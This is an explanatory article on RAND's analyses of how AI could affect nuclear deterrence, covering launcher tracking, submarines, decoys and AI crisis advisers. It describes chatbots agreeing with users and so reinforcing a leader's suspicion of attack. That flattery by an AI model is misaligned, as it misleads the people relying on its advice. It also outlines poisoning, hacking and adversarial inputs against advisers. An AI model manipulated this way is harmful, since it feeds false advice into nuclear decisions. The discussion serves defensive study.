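# RAND's analyses of how artificial intelligence might affect the risk of nuclear war

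## What did RAND's 2018 study ask, and where did its experts disagree?

The RAND Corporation is a non-profit American research organisation that has studied nuclear strategy since the early Cold War. In April 2018 it published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a short report by Edward Geist, a historian of Russia who works on nuclear security, and Andrew Lohn, an engineer. Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040. Their main concern was a government that comes to doubt whether its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. That government might build more weapons, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or in the worst case fire first, even if AI controlled none of the missiles. Geist (2016) had made the related point in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that some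 of the riskiest military uses of AI never select a target. From 2025 RAND turned to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and to the race to build it.

### Deterrence and its kinds of stability

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat depends on the weapons that would survive the attack. In the RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to "strike second". He examined a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He estimated that even if the bombers stood in strong shelters at ten separate bases, any given bomber would have around a one in a million chance of surviving.

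A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already been attacked, and it is "secure" if enough weapons would survive to carry it out. Wohlstetter listed survival as one of several requirements. A retaliatory force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. Geist and Lohn focused mostly on how AI might affect survival and the decision to fire.

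The threat to the survival of nuclear forces comes from counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Once missiles became accurate enough to destroy weapons in fixed silos, the large nuclear powers relied more on submarines. Russia and China also relied more on mobile launchers, which are vehicles or trains that carry missiles and keep moving so they are hard to find and hit. If both sides have a secure second strike, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which any all-out nuclear attack would bring a reply that destroys the attacker's society too.

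Geist and Lohn stress that MAD was a condition both superpowers lived in and hoped to escape. It also left doubt about whether Washington would accept the loss of its own cities to defend Western Europe. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, reckoned that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. The United States built a huge arsenal partly to convince its allies, but its size led Soviet leaders to suspect that it was meant for a first strike. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), a shorter article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes three goals that are often at odds with each other: deterring enemies, assuring allies, and reassuring enemies that they are safe if they behave.

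Strategic stability is the condition in which rivals have no significant incentive to provoke or attack each other. Geist and Lohn divide it by time scale:

- First-strike stability holds when no country can attack out of the blue without fearing devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability keeps a confrontation already under way, such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, from escalating.
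- Arms race stability holds when neither side's forces have an inequality that the other could exploit, so that nobody has to hurry to catch up.

A measure that helps one of these can harm another. The best protection against a surprise attack is overwhelming, automatic retaliation, because the attacker then gains nothing from speed or secrecy. But in a crisis, leaders are under pressure not to back down, and both sides are moving nuclear forces around to send signals. If somebody misreads a movement or a radar screen, automatic retaliation turns that mistake into a war. And if a country buys more weapons to make retaliation certain, its rival may take them for a first-strike force and build more of its own.

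The number of nuclear-armed countries makes this worse. There were six during the Cold War, and five of them saw the Soviet Union as their main enemy. There are now nine, with overlapping rivalries. For instance, when the United States works on tracking a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, Russia and China worry that the technology could eventually threaten them too.

### Perimetr and SAPE

Neither superpower much wanted to let a computer make launch decisions. Geist and Lohn name one exception, from the end of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could give an order. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic system, the "Dead Hand", and seem to have rejected it for Perimetr, which kept a person in the chain. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that officials had to switch the system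 on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, and if it detected one, it tried to contact the political and military leadership. If nobody answered, the decision to launch passed to a junior officer in a bunker, according to a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. However, Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, reports that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials leave open the possibility of a fully automatic version, and that some people questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

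Soviet insiders described Perimetr as a way to make a crisis safer, although it appears to protect against surprise attack while making a crisis more dangerous. Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped build the system, for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. In a passage reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and a second Soviet source explain that Perimetr was meant to restrain their own side, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has no need to launch on a doubtful warning. Both sources had some attachment to the system, but their logic is sound as far as it goes. Guaranteed retaliation can sometimes help in a crisis, provided that the system does not itself launch by mistake.

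The American precedent was the Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment (SAPE), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA took up in the late 1980s. According to Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history written with Philip Shiman, SAPE was supposed to cut the time needed to revise the American plan for nuclear war from the usual eighteen months to three days. It was also supposed to cut the time needed to assign weapons to new targets from eight hours to three minutes, fast enough to do it during an enemy strike. Geist and Lohn write that SAPE would have turned reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bomber crews to attack Soviet mobile launchers. The software would not have controlled any weapon, but together with the sensors and aircraft planned around it, it would have threatened much of the Soviet Union's ability to strike back.

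### The workshops of 2017

RAND held the first of three workshops at its Santa Monica office on 1 May 2017, with 16 participants, many of them its own researchers. The organisers assumed that world politics is easier to foresee than the progress of AI, so they started from political scenarios. In one, the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In another, China gradually builds up to parity with the United States and Russia. In a third, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, without serious consequences for itself. In a fourth, a collapsing North Korean regime attacks South Korea, Japan and China. Participants worked out what forces and sensors each country would have and how it might be tempted to use AI. They seemed to agree that advanced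 AI would make a standoff more dangerous, though they also supposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter.

The clearest disagreement came in San Francisco on 25 May. Of the 19 people there, seven placed themselves in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They included nuclear weapons experts from the national laboratories and prominent AI researchers. One subgroup, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could enable a country to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another subgroup disagreed. It included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from the real thing. This subgroup argued that most learning systems are inherently vulnerable to this sort of deception, so a country could use it to hide its launchers. The groups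 also disagreed about decision support systems, which advise human decision-makers but don't control weapons themselves.

At the third workshop, in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June, 15 people closer to policy discussed these problems. Eight worked on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly AI policy) and two on weapons acquisition, and some came from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. When asked how they would protect American forces from an AI tracking system, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They also discussed the San Francisco argument about deception, the study's main technical disagreement, but reached no consensus, possibly because most of them did not know the technical details.

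Participants were generally pessimistic about arms control for AI itself. Those in San Francisco seemed to agree that the treaties and norms that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons would not work for AI, because the technologies differ too much. Some AI researchers thought governments might control the hardware, since only a few factories make components such as graphics processors, but many others doubted it. Sensors seemed easier to monitor than software. In Arlington, most participants thought controlling AI was neither feasible nor desirable, and many thought it would be impossible without extreme measures such as interning AI researchers. They were more open to using AI to verify other treaties, and one subgroup suggested that a future AI system could itself serve as the arms control regime, judging violations without human input.

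The workshops are good evidence of which arguments informed people took seriously in 2017, but not of how likely any outcome is. At most 50 people took part (fewer if anyone came twice), all invited by RAND. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, so readers cannot tell who said what. Geist and Lohn report no vote and no probability for any outcome, and their findings are no more precise than phrases like "seemed to agree". They also remark that the AI engineers present were probably more interested in AI safety than their colleagues generally are, so the sceptical view may have been underrepresented. Small expert samples are still normal in this field. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) based its study of AI and nuclear security on interviews with 32 experts.

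### Which future AI?

Experts at the workshops recognized four schools of thought about where AI was going. Progress might stall, either in an "AI winter", when money and interest dry up, or on a plateau once current techniques mature. It might continue incrementally. AI might make a "limited breakout", a sudden jump that still leaves it below people in some respects, for example because a program that rewrites itself runs into the limits of its hardware. Or machines might reach superintelligence, becoming far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

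Geist and Lohn set the two extremes aside. If AI progress stalled, the nuclear situation would stay much the same, although they concede that the stall could come after AI had already advanced enough to cause trouble. Superintelligence would either save humanity or destroy it, and nuclear weapons would matter little by comparison. They treat the middle cases as one because both lead, by 2040, to AI that beats people at some tasks but still makes mistakes.

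The study's reason for setting aside superintelligence is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to a world in which such a system already exists. It doesn't cover the years before, when governments might fear that a rival is about to build one. RAND's later work on AGI is about those years.

### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Within the middle cases, Geist and Lohn sort opinion into three camps. The Complacents, mostly technically minded people, expected AI to change little. Their best argument was that even in 2040, no AI could collect enough data or reliably tell real launchers from decoys. They also considered judgements about nuclear escalation so broad that a computer could make them better than people only if it were generally more capable than people. This is a strong argument against a narrow AI adviser, but it is reassuring only while general AI remains out of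 reach.

Alarmists thought that AI would make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the strategic balance, and some would never entrust any part of a nuclear decision to an algorithm. A few had worked on earlier attempts to write such algorithms and were uneasy about how badly the algorithms had performed. The Alarmist case is hard to answer on technical grounds because it does not require the AI to work. If a country merely believes that an enemy can find its launchers, it comes under pressure to strike first or enlarge its arsenal. Even if the Complacents were right about decoys, their point would relieve that pressure only if the country's government believed it too.

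The Subversionists based their argument on how easily an adversary can fool machine learning. Researchers had shown, for example, that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label it as whatever the attacker chooses. The effect on stability depends on which system is fooled. Stability can be restored if a country is confident that it can deceive the system hunting its launchers, because it can then rely on its second strike again. But an aggressor confident that it can deceive the system meant to recognise an incoming attack may begin to think a first strike is possible.

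RAND's authors chose these labels, and the groups are not sharply separated. A popular account of the same workshops, the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), divides the experts differently. It groups the worry about deception with general scepticism about the technology, and its third group is optimists who hoped that a very reliable AI might one day save people from their own mistakes under pressure.

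### Why belief can be enough

Geist and Lohn side with the Alarmists on the central point. They write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Perception matters in deterrence because a government plans around what it thinks its rival can do, and it cannot be sure that a rival able to disarm it won't do so. In the World Economic Forum's article, Geist speaks of "itchier trigger fingers" among people who are still nominally in control.

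The second claim is harder to accept. The reasoning is presumably that a half-working system leaves the other side uncertain, while one that plainly works would push it to replace its launchers with something else. But a working system also makes a disarming strike possible, so it is hardly safer than a half-working one until the replacement is built.

Geist and Lohn draw their evidence mainly from Russia. In 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a briefing slide for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a very large warhead to the American coast and steer itself around the defences. Western observers saw a doomsday weapon, but Geist and Lohn read it as a last-resort second strike from leaders who feared American counterforce and missile defences. Russia also returned to large silo-based missiles that it had planned to give up. It had expected mobile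 launchers to keep its forces safe, and as its confidence in them fell, it moved towards launching during an attack instead of retaliating afterwards. These expensive decisions suggest that fear of a possible capability can reshape an arsenal. However, missile defence and accurate conventional weapons fed the same fear, so the decisions don't show how much AI contributed.

The idea was not new. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, an earlier method for evaluating nuclear forces, defined its subject by how each superpower perceives the other's motives. Geist and Lohn say that the problem is not unique to AI, but is more acute with AI because the technology advances quickly and affects so many parts of nuclear strategy. Later work has kept this emphasis. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from another American research organisation, lists the difficulty of judging how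 AI affects the military balance as a separate source of risk. Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

Technical evidence could calm such fears to some extent, but the owner of a tracking system has strong reasons to hide how well it works. Wohlstetter gave an example of how secrecy can mislead even a very able outsider. In 1956 the Nobel prize-winning physicist P. M. S. Blackett judged it unlikely that the Americans had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile, and drew reassuring conclusions about the nuclear balance. Two years later it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads.

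## Could AI let one country destroy another's retaliatory forces?

A disarming strike is an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Against Russia or China, the attacker would have to hit silos, submarines, bombers and mobile launchers at nearly the same time. Geist and Lohn's test case was mobile launchers, which AI might make easier to find.

### Hitting a launcher that moves

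To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must find a vehicle that might be one, confirm that it is real, track it, fire a weapon, and hit the launcher before it moves out of reach. AI could help most with the first three steps, by sorting satellite and radar data faster than human analysts can. An attacker that can't track the launchers can only bombard the areas they patrol, which is impractical unless it can narrow those areas down. American Cold War schemes combined such bombardment with intelligence about how the Soviet Union moved its missiles.

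Geist and Lohn argue that the last two steps would remain hard even if the attacker knew exactly where the launcher was at the moment of firing. They rely on a RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, which accounts for limits in sensing and image processing, each weapon's speed, and the radius within which it destroys a launcher. To be confident of destroying one launcher, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads on Trident II missiles with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would be enough. If the flight took only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

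The model is unpublished, so outsiders can't check what launcher speed it uses. But a simple example, not taken from RAND's model, shows why the flight time matters so much. Suppose a launcher drives away from its last known position at 30 km/h. After ten minutes it can be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square km. After two minutes it can be anywhere within 1 km, an area of about 3 square km. The area is π(vt)², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since the attacker last knew its position, so a flight one-fifth as long leaves an area 1/25 the size. One weapon that destroys launchers within 1 km would cover the whole two-minute area. Covering the ten-minute area would take more than 25 of them, because circles can't cover it without overlapping. Real launchers often keep to roads, so these areas are upper limits.

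Better recognition software might supply a newer target position while the weapon is in flight, though it does not shorten the flight. RAND's chart counts time from the last update rather than from launch, and it includes a version of the Minuteman III missile that receives an update. Geist and Lohn accept that future weapons may fly faster and steer better. They think that to use far fewer warheads, the attacker would still need extremely sophisticated terminal guidance, which homes in on the target at the end of the flight. This seems to be the weakest point in their case, since AI is good at tasks like recognising a vehicle from above. However, a ballistic missile warhead falls so fast that it has very little time to detect the target and steer towards it.

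Geist and Lohn conclude that the danger comes from forces based close to the launchers. Even these would have only minutes to attack, so the country that deployed them would be under pressure to seize any opportunity. The country that owned the launchers would see the forces gathering around its borders and might decide it had to use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could avoid this by making verifiable agreements not to place such weapons within a certain distance of the launchers.

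This idea is useful because it restricts things that inspectors and satellites can see, rather than software. But a typical cruise missile flies at around 900 km/h, so it covers only 30 km in two minutes. Ships and foreign bases would be too far away to hit a launcher deep inside Russia in that time, and the attacker would need aircraft or drones that were already overhead. An agreement could keep cruise missiles out of a neighbouring country, but it would be much harder to verify that no stealthy aircraft would cross the border in a crisis.

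### Decoys and the limits of computation

In 2018, Geist and Lohn thought it plausible that AI would track mobile launchers well enough to worry people, but not well enough to make the launchers obsolete. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist went further and argued that no one can rely on AI for a complete picture of a battlefield. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two reasons.

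One problem is that the attacker's data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. The attacker therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore. It can't get that theory from the data, because any supporting data could also be wrong.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem needs as it grows. Many arrangements of enemy forces could have produced the same sensor readings. For example, if an attacker has 20 detections and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million combinations. With 40 detections, there are about a trillion. Extra sensors rule out some combinations but also add data for the computer to reconcile. Good algorithms don't check every combination, but Geist argues that in the hardest cases the computing needed still grows faster than anyone can add computers, and that an answer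 is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to this. First, the result holds for the worst possible cases, and a commander may never meet one. This is the more serious limit. A proof about the worst case doesn't show that searching for a few hundred trucks is that hard, although the side hiding them will try to make it so. Second, a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work than the best one. That matters less here than in ordinary war, because an attacker that finds nearly all of the missiles can still lose its cities to the rest.

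The historical record supports Geist's view. Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by the end of the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and no country is known to have this ability.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding its forces. In 2019, he and Blumenthal had already proposed "fog of war machines" in War on the Rocks. This software would plan deceptions, combining decoys, fake radio traffic and careful placement of real equipment so that neither humans nor machines could make sense of what they saw. In the book, Geist argues that the techniques that might find a hidden submarine are also the best tools for hiding one. He expects countries to seek security by impairing their rivals' ability to see.

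*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in January 2026, takes up the idea. It examines hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and recommends that the American military use deception more. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes software that would direct swarms of decoys, time movements for gaps in satellite coverage and sometimes reveal real forces deliberately to add confusion. It also classes the combining of sensor data as "NP-hard", a category of problems whose hardest cases are thought to become too large for any computer to solve. Geist co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for Geist's argument, and it covers warfare in general rather than nuclear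 forces in particular.

Decoys are attractive because they increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. If a country has 100 launchers and destroying each one takes three warheads, the attacker needs 300 warheads. If the country adds 100 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real launchers, the attacker needs 600.

Attacks designed to hide objects from machine learning have turned out to matter less than the Subversionists of 2017 supposed. A later RAND report found that they pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies. They require a lot of knowledge about the target system and are hard to carry out in the field, and cheaper forms of concealment often work better. The report also found that combining different kinds of sensors makes the attacks less effective. This finding is compatible with Geist's claim, despite the apparent contradiction, because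 the two concern different tasks. Comparing a camera image with a radar image may expose one disguised truck, but a disarming strike requires knowing where every launcher is.

Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's military already trains troops in this sort of deception. Troops learn to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to an opponent's AI. The training they describe is for ordinary forces, but launcher crews could use the same methods.

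### Fearon's argument about AGI

The analyses above concern AI that is still limited in some ways. The political scientist James Fearon asks whether AGI, or even superintelligence, would change the answer. He argues that AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable against a country that has arranged its forces to survive one. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

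His main reason is that nobody can test such a strike. It would consist of thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and it would happen once. Even a very capable AI would have no real data for estimating the chance of success, and the results of its simulations would depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check in advance.

Small chances of failure add up quickly. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is still only about 37 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, the attack must be 99.9 per cent reliable against each launcher. In practice the failures would probably not be independent.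 A single software fault, of the kind a full test would reveal, could leave dozens of launchers intact.

Fearon adds that the threatened country would adapt. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air or move its forces at random. If it could no longer rely on missiles to retaliate, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory or hide weapons on the seabed. He cites Poseidon, the Russian underwater drone that Geist and Lohn call Status-6, as evidence that countries respond this way. He also passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

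Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders or the officers who control its weapons, though he doubts that nuclear war would then be among the worst problems. He also concedes that the countermeasures could be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a rival's port would guarantee retaliation, but anyone who found it would take it as preparation for a surprise attack. An attacker could also smuggle weapons to within minutes of the launchers, and no agreement about bases would prevent it. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

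The argument is persuasive about premeditated attacks by a cautious government on a large, well-prepared arsenal. It is less persuasive about attacks on countries with few or poorly hidden weapons, because Fearon's argument applies only to well-arranged forces. He also thinks a planned strike is a less likely danger than a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In such a crisis, a moderate improvement in tracking could do harm even if a disarming strike were still not worth the risk.

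### Submarines

Destroying a country's retaliatory forces can also require finding its submarines. The United States has no mobile launchers, and Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the prospects for finding submarines in a November 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies depend mainly on sound to find submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are very quiet, and shipping is increasing the background noise. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with each other.

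AI could help find submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that can sometimes pick up a submarine's faint wake on the surface. Underwater drones could follow up on the detections. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that most of them have low endurance and limited ability to communicate secretly. The defender can also jam signals or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The attacker would have to find every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

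Winter-Levy cites a recent paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. This is one analyst's forecast, governments keep the best data secret, and submarines have been vulnerable to tracking before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly realise, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the American advantage never became good enough for a disarming strike.

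### The argument from cost

The best recent case that deterrence is in danger is *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), an article by a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks this is because the equipment costs too much, not because physics forbids it. By the mid-2030s, Pimpale argues, AI could do most of the design and engineering work and cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites to watch all the oceans and roads, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any surviving missiles.

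Pimpale frames this as a cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence would cost a tenth as much. A country striking first would then not need to destroy every missile, because it could intercept the few that survived, which weakens Fearon's point about near-perfect reliability. The threatened country could not protect itself simply by building more missiles, because each would cost more than the interceptor needed to stop it.

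Pimpale's figures don't quite support the conclusion. The example assumes that the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only bring its price level with the missile's. Even the tenfold figure is optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, between a third and a half of the total cost would remain, so the saving would be two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require parts and manufacturing to become much cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this for parts (a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components), but this is a much stronger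 assumption.

Pimpale writes that mobile launchers are easy to destroy once the attacker has accurate, current positions, and proposes using submarine-launched missiles that could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. For that flight time, RAND's model required three to five large warheads per launcher. Pimpale also wants to use precise, low-yield warheads to keep deaths in the tens of thousands. That might work against fixed silos, but a smaller explosion covers less ground, so hitting a moving launcher would depend on the terminal guidance that Geist and Lohn thought would be very difficult.

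Cost matters more for tracking submarines. Cheap manufacturing could provide enough drones if their number is the main obstacle, but it would help much less if the obstacle is how far sound travels and how long a drone's batteries last. Pimpale acknowledges that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and that radar detects their wakes only in certain conditions. Laser sensors could find stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but they need clear weather.

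Pimpale's list of what the threatened country could do includes a larger arsenal, sabotage of the rival's AI and a treaty, but not decoys or concealment. This is a serious omission, because these may have the best cost-exchange ratio of any countermeasure. In the interview, Lalwani mentions vehicles that imitate launchers and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy adds that a country could make its launchers drive faster. In the example above, doubling their speed to 60 km/h would quadruple the area the attacker has to cover. A country could take any of these measures without having AI as good as the attacker's.

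### Whether defenders would have time

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. They argue in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) that even a 95 per cent effective strike would leave Russia or China able to do terrible damage. They doubt that a president would fire hundreds of nuclear weapons because an AI system reported that it had found every target.

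But they add that if AI improves faster than countries can adapt their forces, there could be periods when an arsenal is vulnerable. Countries can put up netting quickly, but a new class of submarine takes many years. An attacker would also need time to build the satellites and weapons and train people to use them. The projects Pimpale describes would be hard to hide, and a rival that saw thousands of radar satellites go up would have some warning.

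Winter-Levy notes that if the United States used AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects, its adversaries might not notice. A country that doesn't know its launchers have become easier to find may not build decoys in time. Russia seems unlikely to underestimate the threat because, according to Geist and Lohn, its military analysts tend to assume the worst about American capabilities. It is more likely to prepare for an American ability that doesn't exist.

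## Could AI advice make leaders more or less likely to use nuclear weapons?

Geist and Lohn's second test case is a decision support system that advises leaders in a crisis. They thought the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control of its launchers. But AI can affect a war through advice alone, as computer simulations and data analysis already do when leaders rely on them. An AI adviser might estimate whether a rival is preparing to attack, or whether a warning of incoming missiles is genuine.

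The danger of an AI adviser is that its owner will overrate it and act on bad advice. With an AI that tracks launchers, the danger comes from a rival overrating the system. The adviser's owner should find the error easier to correct, because they have every reason to look for its flaws, while the owner of a tracking system gains by hiding them. However, nobody can test an adviser in a real nuclear war.

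### How an adviser could win too much trust

In 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat the world champion at Go. DeepMind was already working on StarCraft, a computer game that involves armies and supplies and has much less clearly defined moves. Geist and Lohn expected that by 2040 AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human. Commanders would then probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. AI's everyday success at planning routes and answering emails would add to their confidence.

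Younger workshop participants seemed more willing than older ones to use decision support systems. This suggests that the leaders of 2040 will be more willing than today's leaders, but Geist and Lohn present the age difference only as an anecdote.

An AI's success at other tasks is poor evidence that it would give good advice about nuclear war. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so there are no real data to learn from. Geist and Lohn concede that simulations and exercises might help, and that human advisers lack the same data. But while leaders know that no general has fought a nuclear war, they may not realise that an AI that does very well in wargames has learned only what the designers of those wargames assumed.

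Chatbots may also encourage misplaced trust by agreeing with their users. A Princeton paper quoted by Defense One (2026), an American defence news site, found that talking to a popular chatbot had much the same effect on people as seeing evidence for their existing beliefs. They became more confident but got no closer to the truth. If a president already suspected an attack, a chatbot might therefore agree instead of offering a second opinion.

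### Deceiving the adviser

Everyone involved in planning a route wants the plan to work, but in a nuclear crisis the rival wants the adviser to fail. Geist and Lohn describe three weaknesses that a rival could exploit:

- Hacking. An intruder could change the data that enter the system, its conclusions, or what appears on the leader's screen.
- Corrupted training data. An insider or a hacker could replace the examples from which the system learns, or a rival could plant false ones in public sources. A rival could also behave in a misleading way for long enough to set a false precedent.
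- Manipulated inputs. Even after training, carefully chosen inputs can lead a good system to the wrong answer, and the attacker doesn't need access to the system to find them.

The Subversionists' favourite demonstrations of the last weakness used images. An AI nuclear adviser would be harder to fool, because the attacker may not know what information it uses or what conclusions it can reach. The attacker might have to move forces in a certain pattern or issue statements in a certain order. Geist and Lohn think such an attack is possible, at least in principle.

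A rival might also attack because it wrongly believes it has found a pattern of launches that the AI will classify as harmless. Geist and Lohn want developers to test any adviser against simulated adversaries. They admit that such testing is fully effective only if testers can imagine every possible attack, which no tester of a military system can do.

The Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, raised similar worries in March 2026. According to Defense One, he said that military users might come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool, and that a rogue developer could poison the model. He was partly defending the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that President Trump had barred from federal use, but the risk would exist with any supplier.

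Deception can also make leaders doubt true information. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, warns that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A leader who has lost that confidence might ignore a correct report that no attack is coming.

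### Early warning and the 1983 false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Geist and Lohn use the incident to show the danger of planning to launch while under attack, since a malfunction could make a country retaliate for an attack that never happened. AI could reduce this danger by making early warning more reliable.

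An example with invented numbers shows how much better warning software could help. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent. If better software cuts false alarms to one day in a million, that chance rises to about 50 per cent. But in a crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, and they would then think an alarm from even the older system was 99 per cent likely to be real. The better software makes false alarms ten times rarer, but it also gives officials more reason to believe the ones that remain.

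Geist and Lohn themselves object that confidence could be "a mixed blessing". An aggressor that thinks it can predict a rival's response may risk provocations that uncertainty would have deterred.

The 1983 incident also supports the opposite view, because a person stopped the error by doubting a machine. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a roundtable on AI and nuclear risk with more than 60 participants. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a warning that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites could make accidental errors more likely. One panellist argued that slow decisions can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy. AI advice that saves leaders ten minutes helps only if they use that time to check the warning.

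### Fewer misreadings

Geist and Lohn also describe how better intelligence could start a virtuous circle. If no country could prepare an attack in secret, rivals would have less to fear and allies would need less reassurance. The United States could then manage with a smaller arsenal, which would further reassure its rivals.

They attach three demanding conditions to this. All countries would need equally good intelligence, since a country that fell behind would feel exposed and become more suspicious. Rivals' intentions would have to be benign, because accurate intelligence about a hostile government would only confirm its hostility. And officials' confidence in the whole system, including the parts that don't use AI, would have to be justified. Another difficulty is that satellites able to show a rival's launchers aren't preparing to fire also show where those launchers are, so the same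 information could reassure one country and threaten the other.

### The break-in period

Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Geist and Lohn call this the break-in period. The participants expected the risk to fall as the technology improved and people learned its limits. AI would eventually make fewer mistakes than the humans it replaced and become stabilising.

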